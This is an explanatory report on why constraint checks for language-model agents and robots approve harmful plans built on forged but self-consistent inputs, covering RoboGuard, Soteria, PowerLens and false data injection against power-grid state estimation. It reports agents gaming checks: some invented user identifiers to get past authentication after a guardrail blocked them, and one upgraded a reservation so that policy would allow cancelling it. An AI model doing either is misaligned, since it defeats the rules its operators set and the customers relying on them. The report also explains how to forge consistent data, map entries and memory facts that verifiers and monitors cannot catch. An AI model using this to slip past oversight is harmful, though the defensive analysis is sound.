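# Why constraint checks approve plans built on false but consistent inputs

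## How a plan check works and how a false input gets past it

A plan check is a software module that tests a proposed sequence of actions against stated rules before a machine carries them out. Engineers now use these modules to check plans from language models, because a model can write a plan that nobody has reviewed, such as a route for a robot, a batch of payments or a change to a network's configuration. The model's output may be unreliable, so a simpler and stricter component controls which plans go ahead. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems in network and IT operations, describes this division of labour, in which the agent proposes actions and the surrounding system controls which are permitted and when.

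A plan check compares a plan with the rules using a description of the situation, which somebody may have falsified. If the false entries are consistent with each other, even a check with no bugs can approve a plan that causes the harm the rules exist to prevent.

### From context to action

The planner, often a language model, turns a goal and the available information into a sequence of actions. The context is everything the planner reads before it acts: instructions, retrieved documents, memory, sensor readings and the outputs of software tools. Some of this information deserves more trust than the rest. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mail service generates an email's sender field, while a stranger can write anything in the body. The plan check tests the proposed plan against constraints, which are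 rules that a plan must satisfy, such as a limit, a required order of steps or a required approval. A plan that passes goes to the executor, which drives the motors or sends the commands.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) gives an example in which a language model writes a seven-step plan for heating a pot. The check starts with a description of the kitchen and a safety rule under which microwave use is unsafe when three conditions all hold. For each step, it updates the description to match what the step should do, then tests the rule. The first six steps pass. At the seventh, all three conditions hold, so the check labels the plan unsafe and sends the model a message that the plan has failed verification.

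The check was useful there because the hazard emerged only at the last step. But it calculated every intermediate state from a description of the kitchen, without comparing that description with the kitchen itself.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts checks by whether they act before, during or after execution. A check that runs during execution can use a fresh description before each action, but this helps only if the forger has not tampered with its source.

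### The recorded state and the true state

The recorded state is the situation as the system's inputs describe it, and the true state is the actual situation. Plan checks use the recorded state, but whether a plan hurts anyone depends on the true state.

Dantas and colleagues write a plan as a finite sequence of actions, $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and a constraint as a formula $\varphi$. Verification determines whether $\pi \models \varphi$, read "$\pi$ satisfies $\varphi$". This notation omits the initial state, which matters because the same actions lead to different states from different starting points. In *SafeInferCom*, a study of robot task planning, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) include it explicitly. Their checker receives a model of how actions change things, an initial state, a goal and a set of constraints, and it tests the whole sequence of states that the plan produces from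 that initial state. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) also defines safety relative to an initial state. A danger counter starts at zero in that state, and a plan counts as safe only if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero.

Write $\tau(\pi, s)$ for the chain of states that plan $\pi$ produces from starting state $s$. Let $\hat{s}$ be the recorded state and $s$ the true one. Then:

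$$\text{the check establishes}\quad \tau(\pi, \hat{s}) \models \varphi$$

$$\text{safety requires}\quad \tau(\pi, s) \models \varphi$$

The first line implies the second if $\hat{s} = s$, or if the two states differ only in ways that don't affect the constraint. This is why most small errors in records are harmless. Every plan has a set of starting states from which it is safe, and the check tests whether $\hat{s}$ belongs to that set. If $\hat{s}$ is in the set but $s$ is not, the check approves a plan that causes harm. In the reverse case, it blocks a safe plan.

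Xu and colleagues acknowledge that any guarantee they give is relative to the supplied specification and does not cover perception failures, omissions from the model, or grounding errors. Grounding means tying a claim to evidence about the true state.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the true state from what the robot knows about it. The safety condition applies to the true state, but the robot can act only on its knowledge, so it can meet the condition only indirectly. The paper therefore assumes no relation between the inventory record and the truth. It bars the record from the store of verified facts that the robot must consult before any irreversible action, and fills that store with measurements instead. Its safety theorem then holds for any planner and any record, assuming that conclusive measurements are correct and that the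 facts trusted at the outset are true. Safety now depends on the sensors instead of the record, which is a large improvement unless a forger who can edit records can also tamper with the sensors, in which case it is no improvement.

### A tank that overflows with its books in order

Suppose a tank can hold 1,000 litres and now contains 800. Its log records an opening level of 500, a delivery of 600 and withdrawals of 300. These entries match the current level, because 500 + 600 − 300 = 800. The only constraint is that the level must never exceed 1,000.

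Someone with access to the database now deletes the delivery record and changes the recorded level to 200 litres. These entries are poisoned inputs, meaning information in the context that someone has deliberately falsified. They are also self-consistent, because they contradict neither one another nor the system's model of how things work (500 − 300 = 200). An operator asks for a nearly full tank, and the planner proposes to add 700 litres. The check computes 200 + 700 = 900, which is below the limit of 1,000, and approves the plan. The executor opens the valve. But the tank already holds 800 litres, so adding 700 brings the total to 1,500, and 500 litres spill onto the floor.

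Adding 700 litres is safe at any starting level up to 300 litres. The only error is that the recorded level is within that range when the true level is above it.

A lazier forger would have left traces. The table gives the four possibilities.

| Entries the forger changes | Level implied by the log | Level entry | Do they agree? | Check on adding 700 litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 800 | Yes | Rejects (1,500) |
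| Level only | 800 | 200 | No | Approves (900) |
| Delivery only | 200 | 800 | No | Rejects (1,500) |
| Level and delivery | 200 | 200 | Yes | Approves (900) |

If the forger changes only the level, the log still contains the delivery, which implies 800 litres, while the level entry shows 200. Anyone who compares the two will find the contradiction, but the constraint check still approves the plan because it uses only the level entry. A contradiction exposes a forgery only if somebody has programmed a comparison, separate from the constraint check.

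False entries are also easy to make consistent here, because a single equation links them. For any false level of 200 litres or more, a forger can enter a delivery total 200 litres lower. More equations make forgery harder, but for some systems there are proofs that no comparison of the entries can detect it.

Experiments on water equipment follow the same pattern. In *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (2019), the attacker changes a tank's level reading from 48% to 40%. The controller treats 40% as very low and calls for more water, and the tank overflows. Detecting such an attack depends on how many readings the attacker controls. In one attack recorded on SWaT, a water treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, a level reading falls by a millimetre per second while the flow meters show the tank filling. *Physics-Attested Federated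 Learning* (2026) shows that a mass balance, which predicts the change in level from the metered flows, exposes this attack.

In a scenario from *Attack Rules* (2021), an attacker holds an inlet valve open and fakes a normal level reading, so the operator doesn't see the level rise and the level monitor raises no alarm. The inlet flow meter would still register water going in, so the attacker would also have to fake the flow reading to pass a mass balance check. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) gives a method for computing false readings that satisfy both mass and energy balance in water networks. To use it, the attacker needs either the relevant parameters, learned or approximated, or the operator's own state estimates for the sensors under attack.

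### What a gauge out of the forger's reach adds

If the tank has a second gauge that the forger cannot reach, and that gauge shows 800 while the record shows 200, the system has a reason to stop. The second gauge provides independent evidence, meaning evidence that whoever falsified the inputs could not also alter.

The disagreement alone does not show which figure is wrong, and a broken gauge could also cause it, but the system can stop without knowing the cause. The gauge does not have to be precise either. To approve the addition of 700 litres, the system only needs to establish that the level is at or below 300 litres, and a float switch at that mark would be enough. Huang and colleagues similarly limit what their robot has to measure. Before an irreversible action, it must check only the preconditions it has not yet verified.

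Whether instruments are independent depends on who can alter their readings, so the number of instruments is a poor guide. If a new gauge reports to the same database as the old one, a forger only has to edit one more entry. *Quantifying Attacker Capability Via Model Checking Multiple Properties (Extended Version)* (2018) formally models a SWaT tank with a level sensor and a pressure sensor, and represents the real water level separately. Pressure rises in proportion to depth, so falsifying only the level reading makes the two readings inconsistent. An attacker who falsifies both in proportion keeps them consistent, because the check compares the readings only with each other and not with the real level.

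A second plan check will also compute 900 if it takes its description from the same recorded state as the first. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns more generally that planners and the monitors meant to supervise them may share sensors, internal states or clocks, in which case they fail together.

Comparisons need a tolerance too, because gauges are imperfect. The detector in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) averages the difference between the expected and measured levels over a run of readings and signals an attack when the average exceeds a threshold chosen by experiment. A lower threshold leaves an attacker less room to falsify readings but blocks more legitimate plans. Evaluating a defence therefore requires both the attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that lead to the action the attacker wanted) and the false rejection rate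 (the share of legitimate actions that a check blocks or sends to a human).

Two further remedies change how the system handles information and leave the tank as it is. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. In the example, it would show that someone deleted a delivery and which account they used, provided the forger could not edit the provenance too. Isolation keeps untrusted information away from the component that decides which actions are allowed. In the example, the check would take the level from the protected gauge and ignore the log.

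### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Plan checks are meant to catch plans that break a rule. For example, if the record correctly shows 800 litres and the planner proposes to add 700, the check rejects the plan. The microwave plan also breaks a rule.

A plan check can also approve a dangerous plan because a rule is missing. Suppose the tank holds acid and the delivery is bleach. The delivery fits in the tank and the record is accurate, but nobody wrote a constraint against mixing the two. Adding one would fix this, but constraints are hard to write correctly. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems, kept their intended meaning.

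The inputs contradict each other because the log implies 800 and the level entry shows 200. Comparing the two reveals the problem, but a plan check may not compare them.

A plan check can fail when its rule is correct but its inputs are false and consistent with one another. The rest of this report covers this failure.

Adding more rules does not solve the problem if they use the same recorded level, because they inherit the error in it. Suppose the plant adds a rule that the tank must keep 50 litres of headroom. The forged plan still passes, at 900 litres against a limit of 950. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run on large pretrained models, distinguishes the difficulty of listing every safety rule from the risk that the verifier may depend on a state that nobody should trust. According to the survey,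 even a perfectly built verifier can mislead if someone has forged the state it verifies.

A rule that does not use the level can limit the damage. With a cap of 200 litres per addition, the tank would have reached exactly 1,000 litres. But the cap would also have stopped anyone from refilling an empty tank in one go, a usual drawback of rules that ignore the tank's state.

Most research has addressed other problems. Of the 61 defences that Liu and colleagues catalogued, 46 cover the interface where a model's output becomes action, and 8 cover the robot's picture of the world. Only 4 of the 58 attacks they catalogued target that picture directly. These counts measure what researchers have chosen to study, as Liu and colleagues caution, not how often attacks happen.

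### No instruction, and sometimes no attacker

Much of the work on attacks against AI agents concerns prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an AI system reads to change what the system does. The best-known form is an order, such as a line in an email telling the agent to forward confidential messages. A filter can look for orders, but the forged tank record has only a missing row and a wrong number.

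Liu and colleagues call this the difference between instruction integrity and fact integrity. A planner given forged facts can follow the user's request and still derive the wrong plan. Choi and colleagues describe the same problem in office software and count it as a second kind of prompt injection, in which the agent continues the user's task but uses the attacker's data. In their example, the body of one email contains text formatted like a second email from another sender, and the model mistakes that text for a real message.

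Agents that keep a long-term memory are open to a slower version of this attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes "policy conformant fact injection", in which the attacker presents an invented fact as ordinary knowledge and the agent stores it because it seems relevant. The paper classes this as a weak-signal attack because no pattern in the text distinguishes it from legitimate content. Better filtering alone may not solve the problem, since an agent has to read data to decide anything. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) identifies this need as the opening for what it calls judgment manipulation.

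An honest mistake can do the same damage as deliberate deception. A robot that misperceives an obstacle hits it just as hard whether the cause was bad light or a pattern someone painted to deceive the camera. Bilal and colleagues warn that the tickets and written procedures used in IT operations may be stale, incomplete or malicious. In each case, they recommend using them as leads, then confirming or rejecting them against independent evidence. In the lunar scenario of Huang and colleagues, the inventory lists a spare module that turns out to be unusable, though nobody forged the entry. In their simulated missions with reliable measurements, a policy of acting on unverified assumptions led to a hazardous action in 7% of trials.

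Accidental errors tend to leave contradictions. If a clerk loses the delivery note for the 600 litres, the log adds up to 200 litres while the level sensor still shows 800. The exception is a plant that has no level sensor and computes the level from the log. There, losing the note makes both the log total and the computed level 200, so the record is false but consistent by accident.

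## What existing plan checkers guarantee and what they assume

Papers that introduce a plan checker usually give a proof or measurements and state the assumptions behind the result. These assumptions often appear in a definition or a short paragraph on limitations, where readers can easily miss them. When the inputs are false but self-consistent, the assumptions matter more than the headline result because they show which part of the system relies on the recorded state without testing it.

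### Rules written from a map of the scene

RoboGuard is a guardrail for robots whose plans come from a language model. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested it mainly against jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety training (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025).

Before the robot starts work, a designer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's commands and a few rules in ordinary language. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. These rules name no rooms or objects, so software cannot test a plan against them directly. A second language model, the "root of trust", translates them for the current scene. It receives the rules, the description of the robot and a map, but not the user's request, and works through each rule to work out what it forbids there.

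The map is a graph. Its nodes are regions the robot can enter and objects, a category that includes people. Its edges show which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object. Suppose the map puts a person in region 2. For the rule about harming nobody, the model might write:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 2})$$

This is a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time and in what order. $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 2. With the operators for "eventually" and "until", a rule can also require the robot to stay out of a room until it has announced itself. RoboGuard joins the formulas for all the rules into one, $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$.

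The final test does not use a language model. Software converts $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and feeds it the plan's actions one at a time. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise RoboGuard withholds the plan and returns the safety formula for the robot to satisfy instead. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes, even if an attacker fully controls it.

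The tests used 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander, in three types of simulated environment. The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, automatically searches for wording that makes the planner accept a harmful request.

| Attack | What the attacker could see | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing | 1.3% | 0.2% |
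| Request inside a jailbreak template | Nothing | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on an unguarded planner | Nothing of RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run on the guarded robot | RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with the map | The map's contents | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with the formulas | The generated rules | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with both | The map and RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

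RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without the guardrail and with none of them when it was in place. The failures in simulation came from the translation step, where the model sometimes missed a rule that the scene required, for instance by not recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

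These are strong results, but every attack in the table is a prompt. Some attackers could see the map and use it to write better prompts, but none falsified it. One trial on the real robot suggests that a map falsified to hide people could keep RoboGuard from blocking a collision. The researchers asked the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at the start, so RoboGuard generated no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot's sensors had added a person to the map, RoboGuard generated a constraint and blocked the collision.

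If someone deletes the person's node, RoboGuard never creates that rule. If they also delete the node's edges, the map is still well-formed and consistent, and a plan to enter region 2 passes. A forger could also move the node to region 1. RoboGuard would then keep the robot out of region 1, which is empty, and let it into region 2, where the person is.

This differs from the tank, where the rule was fixed and only the starting level was false. Here the false input changes the rule. Let $\varphi_{\hat{s}}$ be the formula that RoboGuard derives from the recorded scene, and $\varphi_{s}$ the one it would derive from the true scene. For a plan $\pi$ that passes:

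$$\text{the theorem establishes}\quad \pi \models \varphi_{\hat{s}}$$

$$\text{safety requires}\quad \pi \models \varphi_{s}$$

A better translating model would not close this gap, because even a correct translation would rely on the wrong map. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for "an accurate world model" as their first limitation, warn that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures, and leave the remedy to safeguards on perception. Shielding the root of trust from the user closes one route into it, but anyone who can influence the robot's sensors or mapping software can still reach it through the map.

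### Proofs that depend on what tools return

Office agents act through software tools, such as a function that looks up a booking or issues a refund. Soteria, a checker built for these agents, tries to prove that a whole plan is acceptable before the agent calls any tool (He, Desai and colleagues, *SOTERIA*, 2026).

Each tool has a contract, made up of a precondition that the inputs must meet before a call and a postcondition that the output must meet afterwards. For a payment tool, the precondition might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and the postcondition might require a confirmation number. Separate policy rules govern the sequence of calls. For example, an airline's rule against cancelling a trip that has already begun becomes a condition on the record of calls. Every cancellation must come after a flown-status check on the same reservation that returned "true",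 meaning that the passenger has flown none of the flights.

The agent writes its plan in a small programming language with branches. Soteria translates the plan, the contracts and the policy rules into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. The verifier goes through the plan and keeps a list of conditions on each variable. It cannot run the tools, so at each call it adds the tool's postcondition to the list. It then checks whether the policy rules hold at the end of every path, for all values that satisfy the listed conditions.

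He and colleagues illustrate this with a plan that looks up a reservation, calculates the hours since booking and cancels if 24 or fewer have passed. The plan never checks flown status, so the log of flown-status checks is empty on the path that cancels. Dafny therefore reports an error, and Soteria sends the plan back for repair.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and the proof is sometimes incomplete even after the allowed retries. A monitor therefore checks each call against the contracts and policy rules just before the call runs. Afterwards, it aborts the task if the output doesn't satisfy the postcondition.

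Across 207 tasks and four language models, agents using Soteria broke no rules. With rival methods, at most 93% of tasks in any test were free of violations. Most of the reduction in violations came from the monitor. On 50 airline tasks, proofs alone reduced violations from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another, while the full system, which includes the monitor, reduced both to zero. That result was nearly guaranteed because the evaluation counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. The completion rate is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, against 56% for the best alternative. With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task from 3.1 to 12.5 cents.

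The proofs are sound only if the contracts "faithfully model tool behavior", which He and colleagues list as an assumption. A tool can satisfy its contract and still return a false value, because a postcondition in Soteria's definitions describes the tool's inputs and outputs, not the airline's database or the aircraft. A postcondition can require the number of hours to be positive but not to be correct.

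Suppose a customer booked 26 hours ago and has no other ground for cancelling. Someone with access to the database moves the booking time forward by three hours. The lookup tool returns the stored time, and the time tool uses it to calculate 23 hours. Both outputs meet their contracts, so the plan takes the cancellation branch, the monitor finds every required check in the log, and the airline wrongly cancels the booking. The proof is still correct, because it showed that the plan would apply the policy correctly to every value the tools could return under their contracts, including 23.

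Soteria also has rules about where values come from. A refund amount, for instance, must derive from an earlier reservation lookup. This stops an agent from making up an amount, but if a forger has raised the price stored in the reservation, the inflated refund passes because it derives from a lookup.

Tighter contracts would make forgery harder, as extra comparisons did with the tank's log. For example, the airline could require the booking time to match the payment time, so a forger would have to change both.

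### Conditions that a false reading switches off

Constraint checks are still useful because language models often break plain, well-understood rules, and a check can catch nearly all of those cases. Some of the clearest figures come from *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that adjusts 18 settings on an Android phone to save battery. One component infers what the user is doing, another proposes settings, a third checks them and issues the commands, and a fourth detects when the user changes a setting back.

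The rules use propositional dynamic logic, a language for describing what is true after a series of actions. The expression $[\pi]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds once all the actions in $\pi$ are complete. Two of the rules are:

$$\text{navigation app in use} \rightarrow [\pi](\text{location mode} \ge 3)$$

$$\text{battery} < 10\% \rightarrow [\pi](\text{brightness} \le 512)$$

The first keeps accurate positioning on while someone is navigating. The second dims the phone's screen when the battery is nearly empty, on a brightness scale that runs to 4,096.

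Without the check, 17.0% of the proposed actions broke a rule. The rate was highest for meeting apps, at 28.6%, followed by navigation at 23.4%, because the model kept proposing to save power by disabling things the user needed. With the check, the overall rate fell to 0.59%. The researchers also gave the planner hostile instructions, such as an order to disable all services whatever the consequences. Under these instructions, the violation rate was 24.5% without any check, 7.9% with the hard constraints alone, and 1.6% after they added rules that depend on the user's activity.

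Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.59% to unusual combinations of settings that the rules do not cover. More rules would reduce that figure.

Unlike a warehouse robot, PowerLens can get many of the facts it needs from the phone's own settings, which it reads back after each change to confirm that the command worked. Even so, the 0.59% figure is measured, not proven, because a language model does the checking. The researchers compared eight models for the job and disqualified GPT-4o-mini for applying the wrong category of constraint.

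Both rules above have the form "if this condition holds, then respect this limit". In logic, such a statement is true whenever its condition is false. Suppose the battery has 8% left but the phone reports 40%. The brightness rule then sets no limit, so the check correctly finds that a fully bright screen complies. A forger can therefore defeat a conditional rule by falsifying its condition, which often takes a single entry, without changing the quantity the rule limits.

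A rule's condition can also be misjudged when no one has forged the inputs. PowerLens identified the type of activity correctly 83.0% of the time, ranging from 93.2% for music to 69.3% for content feeds. Some of its rules apply only to particular activities, so a wrong identification can prevent the right rule from being applied. Feng and colleagues report recognition accuracy and violations separately, so it is unclear how often this happened. Recognition also relies on the text and layout of the app on the screen, which the app's developer controls.

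### Mistakes in writing, testing and enforcing rules

The airline and phone examples both rest on the assumptions that someone has written the right rules and that blocking a bad action leaves the system in a safe state. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found weaknesses in both assumptions. They divide the work into specification (expressing a requirement formally), verification (testing a plan against it) and enforcement (acting on the result).

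Specification errors are hard to spot because they look like correct specifications. On the planning benchmark where most translations lost their intended meaning, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid, so a parser would have accepted them. Dantas and colleagues warn that a verifier working from a faulty specification can report no violations for an unsafe plan, which gives its users false assurance. Forged records can also lead a verifier to approve an unsafe plan.

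Verification has a related weakness when a language model builds the formal model of the plan. GPT-5 classified whether plans conformed to their specifications with an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Its formal models were almost always well-formed, but their meaning remained unverified. Other methods avoid this problem by analysing a fixed workflow before anyone uses it. Most deployed agents, however, plan as they go, based on the recorded state at each point.

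In a study covered by the review, a guardrail blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents tried other approaches, and some invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. In those cases, the planner itself supplied the false input.

One defence against invented identifiers is a trusted index, a list of genuine identifiers that the agent can read but not edit. The check looks up each identifier and rejects any that is missing. Some of Soteria's rules similarly require the reservation number in a cancellation to match an earlier lookup. Both measures stop identifiers that refer to nothing. But the index would still accept another customer's real number, or a false one added by a forger with write access. The index is useful because an organisation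 can control who writes to one list more easily than it can control everything its agents read.

An agent can also satisfy a rule by changing the facts. In one of the unguarded runs that He and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The airline's policy allows cancellation of business-class bookings, so the agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full marks. After the upgrade the record was true, so checking it against independent evidence would not have revealed a problem. A rule gives little protection if it depends on a field that the agent can change with its own tools.

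The 5% figure comes from a single study and should be read with caution. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty grade and the other two a moderate one. Other systems have done much better at keeping agents both safe and useful. Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Soteria gives a blocked agent a verified plan to return to. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from blocking an agent without offering an acceptable alternative.

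Dantas and colleagues list attacks on the verification components themselves as an open problem, and they describe adversarial testing of the whole pipeline as systematically absent. The high success rates in this literature therefore come mostly from cases where the agent made mistakes or received hostile requests but the description of the world stayed accurate.

### Evidence as a separate requirement

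Long before language models, network engineers had tools to check whether a proposed configuration would cut off part of a network or break a security policy. Bilal and colleagues want agents to pass such checks as one of several requirements. They define each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read and to make changes, and by the gates it cannot bypass. An "assurance contract" lists the evidence required at that level separately from the gates. In their threat model, they also treat compromised operational evidence and malicious prompts as separate dangers.

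Their example incident shows why the separation is useful. A service slows down after a software update. The agent gathers recent changes and logs, then proposes undoing the update. The proposal goes through policy checks and a test of invariants, which are properties that every change must preserve. The system then runs a canary rollout, applying the change to a small part of the service first and reversing it if the measurements get worse.

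A canary rollout shows what the change does, so if the recorded configuration is false, it may reveal the problem while the damage is still small. It fails if whoever forged the configuration also controls the measurements, and it offers little protection when the first action is irreversible, such as a large payment.

Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change configurations. They also caution that an older network verifier's record justifies using it as a gate but does not show that a language-model agent has used it successfully.

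A robot's recorded state is an estimate even when everyone is honest. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic systems that learn, gives the example of a robot whose gripper closes but fails to secure a mug. The sensor correctly reports a closed gripper, but it would be wrong to record "holding the mug" on the basis of that reading. In the survey's illustration, the robot's task record keeps an attempted grasp separate from a confirmed one.

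A plan check can use the distinction between a closed gripper and a confirmed grasp. For example, a rule might let the robot carry a mug over a person's lap only if it holds the mug securely. If the record has a single field for grasping, a closed gripper satisfies the rule. Separate fields allow the rule to require a confirmed grasp, which needs further evidence, such as a touch sensor that detects slipping. This protects against honest mistakes and against a forger who cannot alter the touch sensor's readings.

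## Proofs that some false inputs cannot be detected

A system can look for forgeries by comparing its inputs with one another, as an operator could compare the tank's delivery log with its level entry. Two mathematical results show when this method fails. The first comes from work on power grids and describes exactly which false readings pass the comparison. The second is about AI agents and applies to any decision rule that receives the same information in a safe situation as in a dangerous one.

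### How a control centre tests its readings

Meters on a power grid measure the power flowing along lines and the power entering or leaving the grid at buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Software at a control centre combines the readings into an estimate of the grid's state. Operators use the estimate to work out which equipment failures would cause trouble and what to do about them, so a false estimate can lead to a harmful decision.

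A grid has more meters than unknowns, so honest readings agree with one another apart from small errors. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write this as:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ is the list of $n$ unknown state variables, and $e$ is the list of measurement errors. Each meter has one row in the matrix $H$, which gives the reading it should show for any state. The entries of $H$ depend on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

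The software chooses the state $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to more precise meters:

$$\hat{x} = (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}Wz$$

The diagonal matrix $W$ holds the weights. The software calculates the residual, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, which is the gap between the readings received and those the estimated state would produce. If the residual's magnitude, $\lVert r \rVert$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the software reports bad data. Engineers know how the residual behaves when no meter gives false readings, so they can set $\tau$ to give a chosen rate of false alarms.

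The test is good at finding broken meters, because a broken meter's reading rarely fits the others. Engineers had also developed methods for detecting several bad readings that affect one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter found that all of these methods still relied on a large residual to detect a problem, so an attacker who kept the residual small could evade them.

### Why matching false readings pass

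Suppose an attacker adds a list of numbers $a$ to the readings, and chooses $a = Hc$, where $c$ is any list of $n$ numbers that are not all zero. The estimate becomes:

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}W(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

The new residual is:

$$r_a = (z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

The estimate has moved by $c$ but the residual has not changed, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. The derivation does not limit the size of $c$, so within this model the attacker can make the error arbitrarily large.

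Substituting the first equation into the false readings shows why:

$$z + Hc = H(x + c) + e$$

The falsified readings are the ones that untampered meters would have sent, with the same errors, if the true state had been $x + c$, so no comparison among them can prove that they are false. An alarm can still go off by chance, but *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) states that the probability of detecting such an attack is no higher than the false alarm rate.

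If there were no measurement errors, these would be the only false readings that leave the residual at zero. Real tests have to tolerate some error, so an attacker can also add changes that don't match any state but are small enough to keep the residual below the threshold. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) extended the attack in this way in the journal version of their paper.

### Three meters and two unknowns

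Suppose two power lines carry $x_1$ and $x_2$ megawatts into a substation and a third line carries the total out. Each line has a meter, and all three are equally precise. Then:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The true flows are 100 and 50, so the meters read 100, 50 and 150, leaving out small errors.

An attacker who changes only the first reading sends 120, 50 and 150. No pair of flows fits these figures exactly. The best fit is about 113.3 and 43.3, which add up to 156.7, and each reading differs from its fitted value by about 6.7. The length of the residual is about 11.5, which sets off an alarm if the threshold is lower. But the three differences are the same size, so the test doesn't show which meter is wrong.

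If the attacker also raises the third reading by 20, the control centre receives 120, 50 and 170. This is the attack with $c = (20, 0)$. The readings fit perfectly, but the estimate of the first flow is 20 megawatts too high.

Protecting the third meter stops that attack, since the total must stay at 150. But an attacker can still change the two flows by amounts that cancel out. With $c = (20, -20)$, the readings become 120, 30 and 150, which also fit perfectly.

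This forgery can get a dangerous plan approved. Suppose the second line has a limit of 60 megawatts and a planner proposes to send 25 more along it. The check adds 25 to the forged reading of 30, gets 55, and approves the plan. But the line already carries 50, so the plan raises it to 75. A check on the total would also pass, because the total is correct. *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2017) describes the same pattern on large grids, where the operator sees demand shift between locations while the total stays the same.

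Now suppose the operator protects the first and third meters. Their readings, 100 and 150, imply that the second flow is 50, so changing the second reading to 30 would create a contradiction. Protecting any two of the three meters would work, because any two readings determine both flows.

### How many meters need protection

Let $H_P$ be the rows of $H$ that belong to the protected meters. An attacker cannot change those readings, so an attack that leaves the residual unchanged needs a $c$, not all zeros, with:

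$$H_P\,c = 0$$

No such $c$ exists if the protected readings alone determine every unknown, that is, if $H_P$ has rank $n$. If they leave even one combination of unknowns undetermined, the attacker can change that combination. Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, call a minimal set of readings that determines every unknown "basic measurements" and show that protecting such a set is necessary and sufficient for detecting these attacks. They also consider independently verifying or measuring selected state variables, which can supply the missing information in place of protected meters.

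The operator must therefore protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns, however many meters the grid has. The IEEE 300-bus system, a standard test case, has 1,122 meters. In the simplified model, its unknowns are the voltage angles at 299 of its buses, measured relative to the remaining one. The operator would have to protect at least 299 well-chosen meters, or about 27% of the total, which is expensive but much cheaper than protecting all of them.

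Operators who can't afford this can protect only the variables that matter most. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (2013) treats this as an optimisation problem, in which the operator chooses which state variables to secure and looks for the cheapest set of meters to protect. In the three-meter example, protecting the first meter secures the first flow but not the second, which would be enough for a plan check whose only rule concerns the first line.

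The condition rules out attacks that do not change the residual, but the test can still miss small errors that keep the residual within the threshold. Suppose the threshold in the example is 5 and the first and third meters are protected. With no other errors present, an attacker can lower the second reading by about 8.6 megawatts without triggering an alarm, which lowers the estimated flow by about 5.7 megawatts. A plan check should therefore leave a margin at least as large as the error that the consistency test can miss.

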